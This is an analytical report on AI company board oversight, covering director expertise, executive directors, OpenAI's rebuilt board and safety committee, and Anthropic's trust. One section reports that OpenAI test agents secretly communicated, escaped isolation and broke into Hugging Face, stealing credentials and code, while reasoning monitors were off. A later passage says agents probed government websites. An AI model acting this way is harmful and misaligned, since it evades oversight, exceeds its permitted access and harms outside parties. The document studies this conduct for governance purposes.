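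A board's safety experts should sit on the committee that examines models before release, since industry experts reduced misreporting only when they served on the audit committee. Recent experience would matter even more than in Wang and colleagues' study, because a researcher who last worked on AI ten years ago left before large language models existed. But the people with the most recent experience also have the closest ties to today's developers. Dass and colleagues note that antitrust law prevents a company from taking directors from its direct competitors, which further limits the choice. That leaves academics, people who have worked for government testing bodies, and researchers who have left a developer and sold their shares. Academics may know less about how companies make decisions in practice, and former employees may hold grudges or hope to return.

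Financial experts are necessary too, because a company that spends as much as OpenAI needs directors who can question its forecasts. But the banking studies are a reason to keep financial experts in the minority on any committee that decides how much danger the public should face, and that includes the two bank chief executives OpenAI appointed in 2026. Experience of running boards may be most useful in the chair, who can insist on proper procedure and get quiet specialists to speak. The case for public-interest directors rests more on loyalty than on skill. They have less reason than financiers to favour investors and less reason than AI researchers to favour building the next model, but there is little research evidence that they oversee executives better.

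A law requiring developers to appoint an AI safety expert, such as the one Fan and Nguyen propose, would have to define who counts as one. According to RMA (2020), a professional association for risk managers, the US Dodd-Frank Act requires large banks to have a risk-management expert on their risk committees but gives no specific criteria for qualifying. The rules on audit committees, by contrast, list the attributes of a financial expert. Regulators can check an accountant's degrees, licences and job titles, but AI safety has no recognised qualification. Without a definition, a developer could satisfy the rule by appointing an executive who once managed a safety team but never examined a model.

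## Should executives sit on the board?

Until November 2023, OpenAI's board had three executive directors (voting members who were also senior employees). It then had none until March 2024, when Altman regained his seat. Studies of listed companies mostly favour having another executive on the board besides the chief executive, especially one whose career does not depend on the chief executive. But these studies measure profit, pay and honest accounting, not safety. An executive may also be able to inform directors without a vote.

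### What executive directors can offer

Executives see the company every day, while outside directors see it only at occasional meetings. An executive who oversaw a model's safety tests would know whether it passed at the first attempt or only after someone changed the test. *Home Alone* (Zorn, Shropshire and colleagues, 2017) draws on earlier theory that a few such insiders make outside directors better monitors. One reason it gives, according to Posner's (2017) summary for the law firm Cooley, is that a chief executive finds it harder to take undeserved credit, or to blame others for a failure, when another director knows what happened.

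A board seat may also make it safer for an executive to disagree with the chief executive. Boards often invite executives who are not directors to give presentations, but Zorn and her co-authors think these executives are unlikely to challenge the chief executive, who can easily fire them. An executive director can also lose their job, but the chief executive alone cannot take away the board seat. At OpenAI's company, only the Foundation or the shareholders can remove a director. Unless their employment contract requires them to resign from the board, a dismissed executive director could attend the next meeting and explain what had happened.

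When executives sit on the board, directors also get to know possible successors to the chief executive. OpenAI's directors lacked a successor who supported their decision when they dismissed Altman. However, *The costs of a (nearly) fully independent board* (Faleye, 2015) suggests that the benefit is limited. Chief executives promoted from within the company did worse at first if they had never served on its board, but the difference disappeared after two years. If boards had been choosing the wrong people because they hardly knew them, the difference should have lasted. Board service seems to train successors more than it helps directors choose them.

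### What can go wrong

Executives who sit on the board judge their own work. A head of research, for example, votes on whether the research department has been careful enough. They can abstain, but by then they will usually have shaped the discussion.

Executives also depend on the chief executive for their pay and prospects, as Zorn and colleagues acknowledge, so adding one to the board may in effect give the chief executive another vote. As in the Condorcet example, a few such votes can make a large board less reliable than a small independent one.

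Excluding executives does not guarantee independence, though. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, measured the fraction of directors who had joined after the chief executive took office. As that fraction rose, chief executives were less likely to be dismissed for poor performance, and their pay rose without becoming more closely tied to results. An outsider who owes the seat to the chief executive may be nearly as deferential as an employee. The measure is crude because it ignores who chose each director, so it would count everyone who has joined OpenAI's board since November 2023.

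Owning shares creates another conflict of interest for executives. Suppose an executive holds $50 million of the company's stock, and the board is considering a delay that would cut the share price by a tenth. The delay would cost the executive $5 million, while an outside director without stock would lose nothing. A ban on voting in such cases, like the one in OpenAI's 2019 rules, would stop the executive from voting, but the executive would still have a reason to make a worrying test result sound better when describing it to the board.

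### Why a stricter board may learn less

A chief executive who tells directors more gets better advice, but also gives them more grounds for interfering. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a board monitors more intensively when it has the chief executive's information, and an independent board is the tougher monitor. A chief executive may therefore prefer to tell an independent board little, so a board friendly to management can be the better choice.

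In a simplified example with invented numbers, the chief executive gains 10 points from the board's advice on a plan and loses 30 if the board blocks it. Directors who don't know the facts always let the plan through.

- A friendly board that knows the facts blocks 20% of plans. The expected cost of informing it is 0.2 × 30 = 6 points, which is less than 10, so the chief executive shares the facts.
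- A strict board that knows the facts blocks 50% of plans. The expected cost is 0.5 × 30 = 15 points, which is more than 10, so the chief executive keeps quiet.

The friendly board ends up blocking one plan in five, and the strict board blocks none.

The result reverses if directors can learn the facts from somebody else. The strict board would then block half the plans, even if the chief executive told it nothing. The model therefore supports independent sources of information as much as it supports friendly directors. The result also depends on how good the board's advice is. If the advice were worth only 5 points, the chief executive would keep even the friendly board uninformed. This could easily happen at an AI developer whose directors know much less about AI than its executives do.

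Executives on the board could keep it better informed in two ways, but these require different people. Loyal executives make the board friendlier, which may encourage the chief executive to be open with it, while candid executives make it harder for the chief executive to hide anything. Three executives sat on OpenAI's board when the company released ChatGPT, and the outside directors still had no warning, which is some evidence against relying on friendliness.

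*Strong Managers, Weak Boards?* (Adams and Ferreira, 2009) uses a related model and concludes that an ownership stake and private benefits have opposite effects on how willing the chief executive is to share information. Presumably a stake encourages openness because good advice raises the share price, while benefits such as prestige and control give the chief executive something to protect from the board. A public mission may change this, because if directors are prepared to sacrifice profit for safety, a chief executive with a large stake has a financial reason to hide safety problems from them.

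The 2007 paper also compares single boards with dual ones, in which one board advises and the other supervises. Dual boards could in principle let a chief executive ask for advice without inviting supervision. This would hardly have worked at OpenAI in 2025, because its two boards shared so many members that anything Altman told one was likely to reach the other.

### One executive or several?

After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, US stock exchanges required listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Many companies went further and removed every executive except the chief executive from the board, leaving what researchers call a lone-insider board. Faleye found that the share of companies with such a board rose from 36% in 1998 to 70% in 2011.

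Zorn and her co-authors studied companies in the S&P 1500, an index of US listed companies, between 2003 and 2014. Their sample contained 1,638 companies, according to Wright State University's *Wright State business researchers contribute to study featured in Forbes* (2017). They used two-stage least squares, a statistical technique intended to separate the effects of a board's structure from the reasons a company chose it.

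Posner reports that chief executives who were the only insiders on their boards received about 81% more pay than their peers, or an extra $4.6 million a year. They earned $7.39 million more than the average of the next four executives, compared with a gap of $4.4 million at companies with other insiders on the board. Companies with only one insider on the board also had about 10% lower profits and were 27% more likely to commit financial misconduct.

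The misconduct result is the most relevant to a safety mission, because it concerns executives who may be hiding bad news. But the increase is relative, so if five in every hundred companies with other insiders misreported, about six in every hundred lone-insider companies would. The study also measured misconduct by counting material corrections to published accounts, and a vigilant board may uncover more errors.

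Faleye's study of 2,900 US firms from 1998 to 2011 also found weaker performance at lone-insider companies. Their return on assets was 0.78 percentage points lower, compared with a sample average of 9.7%, and their Tobin's Q was 4.2% lower, after controlling for board size and the share of independent directors. The gap in return on assets was 0.88 points at companies whose projects outsiders find hard to judge and whose boards have less need to give advice, and 0.47 points elsewhere. An AI developer fits only the first half of that description, because its projects are very hard to judge but it also needs a great deal of outside advice.

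Boards with only one executive may look harmful because struggling companies replaced executives with outsiders under pressure. Faleye responds that these boards became more common every year, whether average profits were rising or falling. This makes reverse causation less likely to be the main explanation, though it could still apply to individual companies.

A powerful chief executive may even benefit from being the only executive on the board. Faleye cites research on 250 large companies from 1981 to 2007, which found that companies were more likely to adopt such a board when the chief executive stood to gain from it and had enough power to get it. The board looks independent, but the chief executive becomes the main link between the directors and the company, and no other executive is there to challenge the chief executive. OpenAI's board took this form when Altman rejoined it.

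Neither study compares these boards with boards that have no executives. The findings are therefore evidence against making the chief executive the only executive on the board, but not against having no executives on it.

### Which executives help?

In *Are All Inside Directors the Same?*, Masulis and Mobbs distinguished executive directors who also sat on an unrelated company's board from those who did not. Executives with an outside directorship have a reputation of their own and better prospects elsewhere, so they depend less on their chief executive. The study used 10,767 annual observations of 2,137 US companies from 1997 to 2006. It excluded financial companies, utilities and companies whose chief executive was 64 or older. Only about a tenth of the executive directors other than chief executives held an outside directorship.

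Companies with an executive director who also held a seat on an outside board had operating returns 1.32 percentage points higher than companies whose executive directors had no outside seat, and a ratio of market to book value 8.8% higher. They also made more profitable acquisitions and were less likely to have to correct overstated profits. Executive directors without an outside seat had no detectable link with better performance.

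Masulis and Mobbs found that past performance did not predict which companies had executive directors with outside seats, which suggests that these seats are not simply a reward for executives at companies already doing well. They also matched companies where an executive gained a first outside seat with similar companies where none did. The ratio of market to book value rose by about 7% in the first group and fell by about 8% in the second, though this test used only 91 matched observations.

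Share prices support the same conclusion. Investors showed no significant reaction when 87 of these executives joined their own companies' boards. When executives later joined an outside board, their home company's shares rose an average of 0.84% over three days. Investors apparently valued an executive's outside recognition more than a seat on their own company's board, though part of the rise may have come from learning that the executive was more able than they had thought.

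Executives without outside seats were more common where the chief executive had served longer and owned more of the company, as one would expect if powerful chief executives fill boards with allies. Masulis and Mobbs's estimates also suggest that companies with any additional insiders had weaker operating performance than those with none. They think such companies are harder to run. The result is still hard to reconcile with Faleye's, and it is a good reason not to assume that just any second executive will improve a board.

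The case for insiders is stronger at companies that do a lot of research. Coles and colleagues (2008) found some evidence that Tobin's Q rises with the share of insiders on the board at research-intensive firms, where company-specific knowledge matters more. Masulis and Mobbs looked at the quarter of companies with the most research spending relative to assets. They found that even executive directors with no seats on other companies' boards were linked to higher market values, and that the association was larger for those with such seats. These findings are only correlations with investors' valuations, but they are relevant to AI developers, which are among the most research-intensive companies.

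A similar pattern holds for executives who chair the board but are not the chief executive. *Is an Outside Chair Always Better?* (Mobbs, 2015) linked such chairs to better performance at firms where company-specific knowledge matters most. Dismissals of the chief executive depended more on poor results where the chair was a skilled insider. Brockman, OpenAI's inside chair until 2023, did not play this kind of role in Altman's dismissal.

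Leading AI researchers may not need an outside directorship to be independent, because rival developers would be eager to hire them. But executives are less independent if they would forfeit shares by leaving, and personal ties can also reduce their independence. For example, the two executives on Anthropic's board, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are brother and sister.

### Does the corporate evidence apply to a nonprofit?

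Listed companies have outside scrutiny that a nonprofit lacks. Zorn and her co-authors found that stock analysts and institutional investors reduced the harm from lone-insider boards. According to Posner, this scrutiny reduced excess pay and poor performance but not misconduct. Nobody trades shares in the OpenAI Foundation. If OpenAI's company listed its shares, analysts would follow it, but mainly to forecast its profits.

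The evidence from nonprofits is less favourable to executives. O'Regan and Oster found that directors monitor more where the executive has less power over the board. This is indirect evidence against giving a nonprofit's chief executive a vote, because such power also comes from long service and influence over who becomes a director. The finding does not contradict the corporate studies, which mostly concern executives other than the chief executive. Both are consistent with the view that boards do worse when one executive dominates them.

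### Five ways to inform the board

| Arrangement | What reaches the board | Who can withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several executive directors | Several first-hand accounts, which may conflict | The executives together, or any who fear the chief executive | They vote on their own work and may vote as a bloc |
| Chief executive as the only executive director | The chief executive's account and the presentations he or she arranges | The chief executive | Directors have no second account to compare |
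| No executive director | Written reports and answers from executives the board invites | The chief executive and those who prepare the papers | Directors may learn of problems late |
| Executives as board observers, who attend but cannot vote | First-hand accounts, with a chance to correct others | The observers, or the chief executive if he or she chooses them | The chief executive can dismiss a candid observer |
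| Direct reports from safety staff, without a seat | Unedited test results and objections | The safety staff, or anyone who denies them data or time | Directors hear only about safety |

Executives who attend board meetings as observers give the board most of the information they would give as directors, but don't vote on their own work. Zorn and her co-authors say that executives who only give presentations have little protection if they contradict the chief executive, and the same is true of observers. The board could reduce this problem by choosing the observers itself and requiring its consent before the company dismisses them or cuts their pay. Observers would also have to leave the room for part of each meeting, because outside directors are unlikely to voice doubts about the chief executive in front of his or her subordinates.

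Direct reporting is narrower but harder to manipulate. The head of safety could send test results to the board's safety committee and the chief executive at the same time, so that the chief executive could dispute them but not edit them first. This channel should carry information such as Murati's allegation that Altman misled her about a safety review. Executives could still hide a planned release from the safety staff or give them too few days to test a model, so the committee would need the release schedule as well as the results. It would also need to hear from the executives, because safety staff can be wrong or can overstate a danger to get a larger budget.

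A nonprofit-controlled developer has two boards and can treat them differently. The company's board makes decisions about products, staff and spending, so it makes sense for the chief executive to sit on it, along with another executive who could easily find work elsewhere. The nonprofit's board judges whether the company is serving the mission, so executives who vote there help to judge themselves. They could attend as observers instead, while safety staff report directly to the nonprofit's board. But if nearly all the outside directors serve on both boards, the people who judge the chief executive at the nonprofit also work with him or her on the company's board.

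## How has OpenAI rebuilt its board since 2023, and has oversight improved?

OpenAI's nonprofit board grew from three directors in November 2023 to eleven in September 2026, and it gained much of the experience its critics had asked for. Its oversight of new models before release has probably improved. One of its committees has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model, whereas in 2022 the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released. But nine of the eleven directors also sit on the company's board, and OpenAI has disclosed little about what any of them knew or decided when its AI systems broke into another company in July 2026.

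### Who joined and who left

The table counts the nonprofit's directors.

| Date | Change | Background | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bret Taylor (chair) and Larry Summers join Adam D'Angelo | Former co-chief executive of Salesforce; former US Treasury secretary; chief executive of Quora | 3 |
| March 2024 | Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo join; Sam Altman returns | Former head of the Gates Foundation; former general counsel of Sony; chief executive of Instacart; chief executive of OpenAI | 7 |
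| June 2024 | Paul Nakasone joins | Retired US Army general, former head of the National Security Agency | 8 |
| August 2024 | Zico Kolter joins | Carnegie Mellon professor who works on AI safety | 9 |
| January 2025 | Adebayo Ogunlesi joins | Head of an infrastructure investment firm | 10 |
| During 2025 | Simo leaves | Became an OpenAI executive | 9 |
| November 2025 | Summers leaves | Resigned after the publication of his emails with Jeffrey Epstein | 8 |
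| July 2026 | David Vélez and Robin Vince join | Chief executives of the banks Nubank and BNY | 10 |
| September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins | AI safety researcher and US government adviser | 11 |

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment from October 2026, still counted eleven directors. OpenAI's latest company news, from early November, did not include another appointment.

After Sutskever left in November 2023, the board had no AI researcher for about nine months, until Kolter joined. Of the six directors who have joined since March 2024, three come from finance, two from AI safety research and one from the military. The three from finance vote on both boards, while the two safety researchers, Kolter and Christiano, vote only at the Foundation and attend the company's board as observers. The company's nine-member board therefore has no specialist in AI safety.

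Vince chairs the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, and he seems well suited to the role. He spent 26 years at Goldman Sachs, where his posts included chief risk officer and treasurer, according to the OpenAI Foundation. A former chief risk officer should be able to judge whether OpenAI can afford the computing power it has promised to buy. Vélez built Nubank into a bank with more than 135 million customers and was earlier a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia. OpenAI was considering a stock-market listing when it appointed them. The listing could come as soon as 2027, according to Dina.

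Christiano ran OpenAI's alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded a nonprofit research group and went to work for the US government's centre for testing AI. The OpenAI Foundation says he remains an adviser there but will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. When he joined the board, he wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of a catastrophic loss of control to an acceptable level (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report). The research on expert boards suggests that a sceptic like him is more useful than an expert who trusts the managers, although his years at OpenAI may make him less of an outsider than his criticism implies.

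His appointment also came about six weeks before a deadline. Under its memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General, OpenAI had a year to ensure that "at least one current NFP director" (NFP means the nonprofit), besides Kolter, served only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had said on its structure page that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that position, which suggested that somebody would give up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI recruited a new director instead of moving an existing one. This clearly satisfies the Delaware Department of Justice, whose terms require two directors who are not on the company's board. It satisfies California's wording if "current" means in office at the deadline, but not if it means in office when the parties signed.

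In June 2026, seven of the OpenAI Foundation's eight directors (88%) also sat on the board of OpenAI Group, the for-profit company the Foundation controls. By September, nine of eleven did (82%). The percentage fell because the Foundation's board grew, but two more people now owe duties to both organisations.

### What OpenAI promised in 2024 and 2025

In March 2024, along with its summary of WilmerHale's review, OpenAI announced new governance guidelines, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, a hotline for anonymous complaints from staff and contractors, and a board committee on mission and strategy. The hotline addressed a weakness, because in 2023 the outside directors had depended on two executives deciding to confide in them. But OpenAI set these policies itself and could have withdrawn them.

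The MOU of October 2025 is harder to get out of, because neither side can end it without the other's written consent and a San Francisco court would settle any dispute. It requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent. Employees and managers do not qualify, nor does anyone with a relationship or interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's board decides whether a director has such a conflict, so the directors rule on one another's independence. The MOU sets no similar requirement for the Foundation's board and does not change how that board chooses its members.

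The company must also have three committees made up only of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. Altman therefore cannot sit on the committee that sets his pay. Members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior company executives must be available every quarter. The office can use these meetings to ask for reasons, but the public does not hear the answers.

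The Foundation controls OpenAI through a special class of shares, and the memorandum lets the Foundation's board decide whether to give them up. OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to changes that would materially reduce the shares' rights. The nine directors who sit on both boards have more than enough votes, so they could propose to end the nonprofit's control of a company they also run. The attorney general would probably go to court, but would have only three weeks to prepare.

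### What the Safety and Security Committee can do

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) was weak at first. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board, with Taylor as chair and D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman as the other members (OpenAI, 2024). In September, Kolter took over as chair, Altman and Taylor left, and the nonprofit's board passed a resolution giving the committee more authority.

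The MOU preserves that authority and describes part of it. The committee oversees and reviews the whole group's safety and security practices for developing and releasing models. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions in that area. The committee can demand extra precautions or stop a release, even if the model passes the company's own tests. Its chair may attend all meetings of the company's board and the board's committees.

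These powers are formally strong, but their limits are hard for outsiders to judge. The September 2024 resolution is not public, and Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that OpenAI has never explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. The campaign asks, for instance, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The chair's right to information also has a gap. Kolter receives everything the company's board regularly receives, and any other safety information shared with that board. This right does not cover incidents that executives do not report to the company's directors. The company must separately give the Foundation reasonable access to employees, research and models, free of charge, but the Foundation's directors would have to know what to ask for.

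The committee may also be less separate from the company than its chair is. In September 2024 its other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, all of whom now sit on the company's board. If they are still members, overlapping directors hold three of the committee's five seats. The memorandum requires OpenAI to tell California in advance about material changes to the committee's authority but does not mention changes to its membership, which the Foundation's board presumably controls.

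The Foundation also faces financial pressure, because it holds a warrant (a right to receive more shares) that pays out if the company's share price rises more than tenfold in 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could bias the committee towards releasing models quickly. The effect on any single decision is probably small, since the directors don't receive the shares themselves. But the Foundation, which is meant to put safety before profit, would have much more money to give away if profits grew quickly.

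### How many votes it takes to dismiss the chief executive

The board of 2023 dismissed Altman by a simple majority. In October 2025, the company reportedly adopted a stricter rule requiring two thirds of its nonemployee directors to agree. The rule became public in May 2026 through court documents from David Schizer, a Columbia law professor and expert witness for Musk, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks. This account calls for some caution because the newsletter is a second-hand source, Schizer was appearing for OpenAI's opponent, and neither the MOU nor Delaware's summary of its terms mentions the threshold.

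If the report is right, the number of votes needed depends on how many outsiders sit on the company's board, not counting Altman, Kolter and Christiano.

| Period | Nonemployee directors | Votes needed at a simple majority | Votes needed at two thirds | Directors who can block at two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| After Summers left in November 2025 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
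| Since July 2026 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 |

Two thirds of eight is 5.33, so six directors must now vote to dismiss the chief executive, one more than a simple majority of the same directors. Between November 2025 and July 2026 the two-thirds rule added no votes, because four out of six is both the smallest majority and exactly two thirds. When Vélez and Vince joined, the requirement rose from four votes to six, but three directors can still block a dismissal.

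Shopifreaks reports Schizer's view that Altman needed the support of only two other directors to keep his job. That would be correct if removing him took two thirds of all seven directors who then had votes, including Altman, since two thirds of seven rounds up to five. If the rule counted only nonemployees, Altman would have had no vote and would have needed three allies. The bylaw's exact wording would show which rule applied.

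The reported rule also removes an obstacle to dismissing a chief executive by excluding employees from the vote. In 2023 the board's three outside directors needed Sutskever's vote to dismiss Altman. Under the new rule, any two of them could have done so without Sutskever. The rule makes a chief executive harder to dismiss when the board is full of outsiders, but easier when it includes several loyal executives.

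The newsletter adds that just over a third of S&P 500 companies still had supermajority rules in 2024, and that most governance organisations see such rules as a way to entrench managers. Those rules are only loosely comparable to OpenAI's, because they usually cover shareholders' votes on matters such as mergers, not a board's vote on its chief executive. A better defence of OpenAI's rule is that four directors acted too hastily in 2023, and a higher threshold makes it harder for a small group to repeat the mistake. But a requirement to investigate and hear the chief executive's side would address haste more directly, without protecting a chief executive whom five of eight outside directors had good reason to distrust.

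#### The Foundation's way round the rule

The Foundation can replace the company's directors at any time, so it can change who votes. Suppose that its board acts by simple majority, which takes six of eleven votes, and that the two-thirds rule counts only directors in office. If five of the company's eight outside directors want to dismiss Altman and three refuse, the motion fails by one vote. But those five also sit on the Foundation's board. If either Kolter or Christiano votes with them there, they have the six votes they need to remove one of the three opponents from the company's board. The motion then passes with the support of five of the remaining seven outside directors, or 71%.

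If Kolter and Christiano both agree, only four of the overlapping directors are needed. Together, the six could remove two opponents from the company's board, leaving the four with exactly two thirds of the six remaining votes. Kolter and Christiano, who have no vote at the company, could therefore decide whether the chief executive stays.

The manoeuvre would be difficult in practice. Altman sits on the Foundation's board and would probably learn of the plan before the second vote. The removed directors would keep their seats at the Foundation, alongside the people who removed them. Delaware is entitled to advance notice of significant changes in governance, which might include the removal of directors. Any delay would also give employees and investors more time to organise, as they did in 2023. Even before the new bylaw, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025)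 described another dismissal of OpenAI's leaders by a future nonprofit board as possible in theory but very unlikely in practice. The immediate consequences for the company, rather than the number of votes, are probably still the directors' main constraint.

### What the board did in the events of 2026

The rebuilt board's hardest challenge came from agents, AI models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Not For Private Gain gives a timeline based largely on OpenAI's own disclosures. From May 2026, agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged messages on an improvised message board. A team at OpenAI noticed the messages but did not understand their significance. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models' hacking ability and advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI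 patched the server and resumed the tests on 7 July.

The agents then got onto the internet and spent a weekend attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They ran code on its servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and did so only after Hugging Face had announced the attack and gone to the police. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

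Nobody outside OpenAI seems to know whether the SSC heard about any of this before the attack. If it did, it misjudged the danger when it let the tests resume on 7 July. It seems more likely that two months of warnings never reached the committee, which is responsible for safety, because the staff themselves had not understood what they were seeing. That would be a failure of OpenAI's internal reporting. It would differ from the release of ChatGPT, which executives knew about and did not mention to the board, because in 2026 the important facts may not have reached the executives either.

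The committee's best-known power would not have helped, because the harm happened during testing rather than after a release. Its authority over how OpenAI develops models would have covered the tests, but to use it the committee would have needed rules about which incidents staff must report and how quickly. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning were not running on these tests. Directors without any technical training could have asked whether the monitors run on every risky test.

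OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. That is the committee's job, but the committee may have to judge its own conduct, much as Taylor and Summers had to supervise a review of the events that put them on the board. Сизов reports that by mid-September Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents and OpenAI had not answered TechCrunch's question about his view of them.

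#### The pauses

In August OpenAI paused some training and testing of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, because the model was approaching the "critical" level of hacking ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on when a model is safe enough to develop or release. On 18 August the company said it would slow its training, add safeguards and rewrite the framework, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. The Associated Press reported a broader pause in late September, after agents had probed US government websites.

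OpenAI presumably lost time and money to these pauses, so they are some evidence that somebody there was willing to put safety first. But the press and the company's critics describe them as company decisions, and the public record does not show whether the committee ordered them, approved them or learned of them afterwards. The committee's role matters because if executives chose a pause, they can also end it when a competitor catches up.

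#### The release of Astra and the shelving of its successor

According to Сизов, the committee has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a model such as Astra, which began to reach customers in early September. So the committee either approved the release or chose not to stop it. Christiano joined about a week later and presumably had no part in the decision.

Shortly before the release, Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI had classed Astra as critical without first updating the framework, which contained no safeguards for models at that level. OpenAI had promised to write those safeguards before any model reached it. The campaign concluded that the company was improvising its precautions, which included isolated test environments and tighter limits on access to tools. Improvised precautions can still be good, but if nobody set a standard in advance, the committee had only its own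 judgement to hold the executives to, and it has not published its reasons.

In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it in internal tests. The committee exists to make this kind of decision, but its role in this one is unknown. OpenAI introduced a different model, GPT-6.1 Terra, on 26 October.

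Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, similarly concluded from a separate episode at OpenAI that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. The *OpenAI Report Card* says that OpenAI disclosed several other incidents only after the one at Hugging Face. Outside investigators may learn more. California's attorney general is looking into the break-in, and on 14 October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

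### What critics and OpenAI say about the first year

The *OpenAI Report Card* finds that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It calls the timing of Christiano's appointment closer to public relations than to good governance. This claim can't be proven, and it would not matter much if he turns out to be an effective director.

Not For Private Gain makes stronger points about conflicts of interest. OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company, about two months after the MOU, and D'Angelo, Altman and Brockman hold shares in Cerebras. Taylor runs Sierra, one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners". Not For Private Gain adds that Nubank and BNY, which Vélez and Vince run, are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website.

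Four of OpenAI's eight nonemployee directors have a reported business link to the company. Under the memorandum, at least five of the board's nine members must be independent, so OpenAI would be in breach if none of the four counted, because only four independent directors would remain. Excluding all four is probably too strict. The New York Stock Exchange disregards a director's business tie unless the payments exceed $1 million or 2% of the other company's revenue, whichever is larger, and for BNY 2% would be hundreds of millions of dollars. D'Angelo's shares and Taylor's partnership deserve more scrutiny, because each man could gain personally from a decision at OpenAI. The company could resolve most of these questions by publishing which directors it treats as independent and why.

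Altman's outside interests are much larger. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, he has more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, including about $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which has been negotiating to sell OpenAI power. Nobody counts him as independent, so oversight of these deals depends on whether the other directors examine them properly. A congressional committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the US securities regulator to look into his dealings before any listing.

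The report card is less reliable on safety. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but by its own account the closures happened over roughly two years, and OpenAI closed two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024. It correctly says that OpenAI dropped the word "safety" from a public version of its mission statement. However, the MOU preserves the mission in the nonprofit's founding certificate, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes that mission as including the safe development of AGI. The most serious item on the list is the closure of the Preparedness team just before the Hugging Face break-in, because the team's job was to anticipate such dangers.

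OpenAI gives a far more favourable account. Its *Built to benefit everyone* calls the company's structure "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today". The OpenAI Foundation says its governance is stronger with people who are prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions, and Christiano's record supports that claim. The Foundation also credits the two attorneys general with improving the framework. Both statements describe the people and the rules, but neither gives an example of a decision that the directors changed.

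### Activity and better oversight

The best example comes from Kolter's 2026 testimony in Musk's lawsuit. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, he also said that the company had not resisted. Kolter was under oath, though he was describing his own committee's work. His testimony shows that directors now see models before the public does and can delay their release, which was not true of ChatGPT.

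It is unclear whether the delays made anyone safer, because Kolter did not publicly identify the models or the committee's concerns. A delay might have led OpenAI to fix a serious fault, or it might have given the directors an extra week to read the test results. The lack of resistance from executives is also ambiguous. They may respect the committee, or it may never have asked them to give up anything important. A refusal to release a model that executives badly wanted to sell would be much better evidence, and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would qualify if the committee turned out to be responsible.

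Most of the other changes since 2023 show only that the board has been active. It has added twelve people, counting Altman's return, and set up committees, and its overlapping directors must attend annual training. These changes may well improve oversight, but a passive board could have made all of them. The events of July 2026 count against the rebuilt board, though not conclusively. OpenAI's agents did serious harm after two months of warnings, and no public account mentions a director who asked about them.

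The committee's lack of staff may explain part of this. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public sign that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee OpenAI, although it had hired people to give away its money. The Foundation had not appointed its own chief executive either. A few part-time directors could not have read tens of thousands of messages between agents, but two or three full-time investigators with access to OpenAI's incident reports might have noticed that tests had resumed three days after a crash. The MOU obliges the company to provide whatever staff and resources the Foundation reasonably needs, although the *OpenAI Report Card* says it obliges the Foundation to staff the committee properly. If the company and the Foundation disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides, so the directors could give the committee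 investigators whenever they chose to.

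## What does Anthropic's trust show about letting an outside body choose directors?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors, and none of its trustees sits on the board. This avoids a weakness of the OpenAI Foundation, most of whose directors also sit on the board they oversee. But the trustees cannot directly stop a model's release, they left one of their four board seats empty for months in 2026, and Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to overrule them. Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 left the trust's formal powers over the board largely unchanged but strengthened the founders.

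### How the trustees choose directors

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by lawyers who helped design it, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three. The board has since grown to seven seats, and the trust fills four of them. The trust's power comes from a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and has no expiry date. The share lets the trustees elect and remove those four directors, but generally gives them no vote on other shareholder matters.

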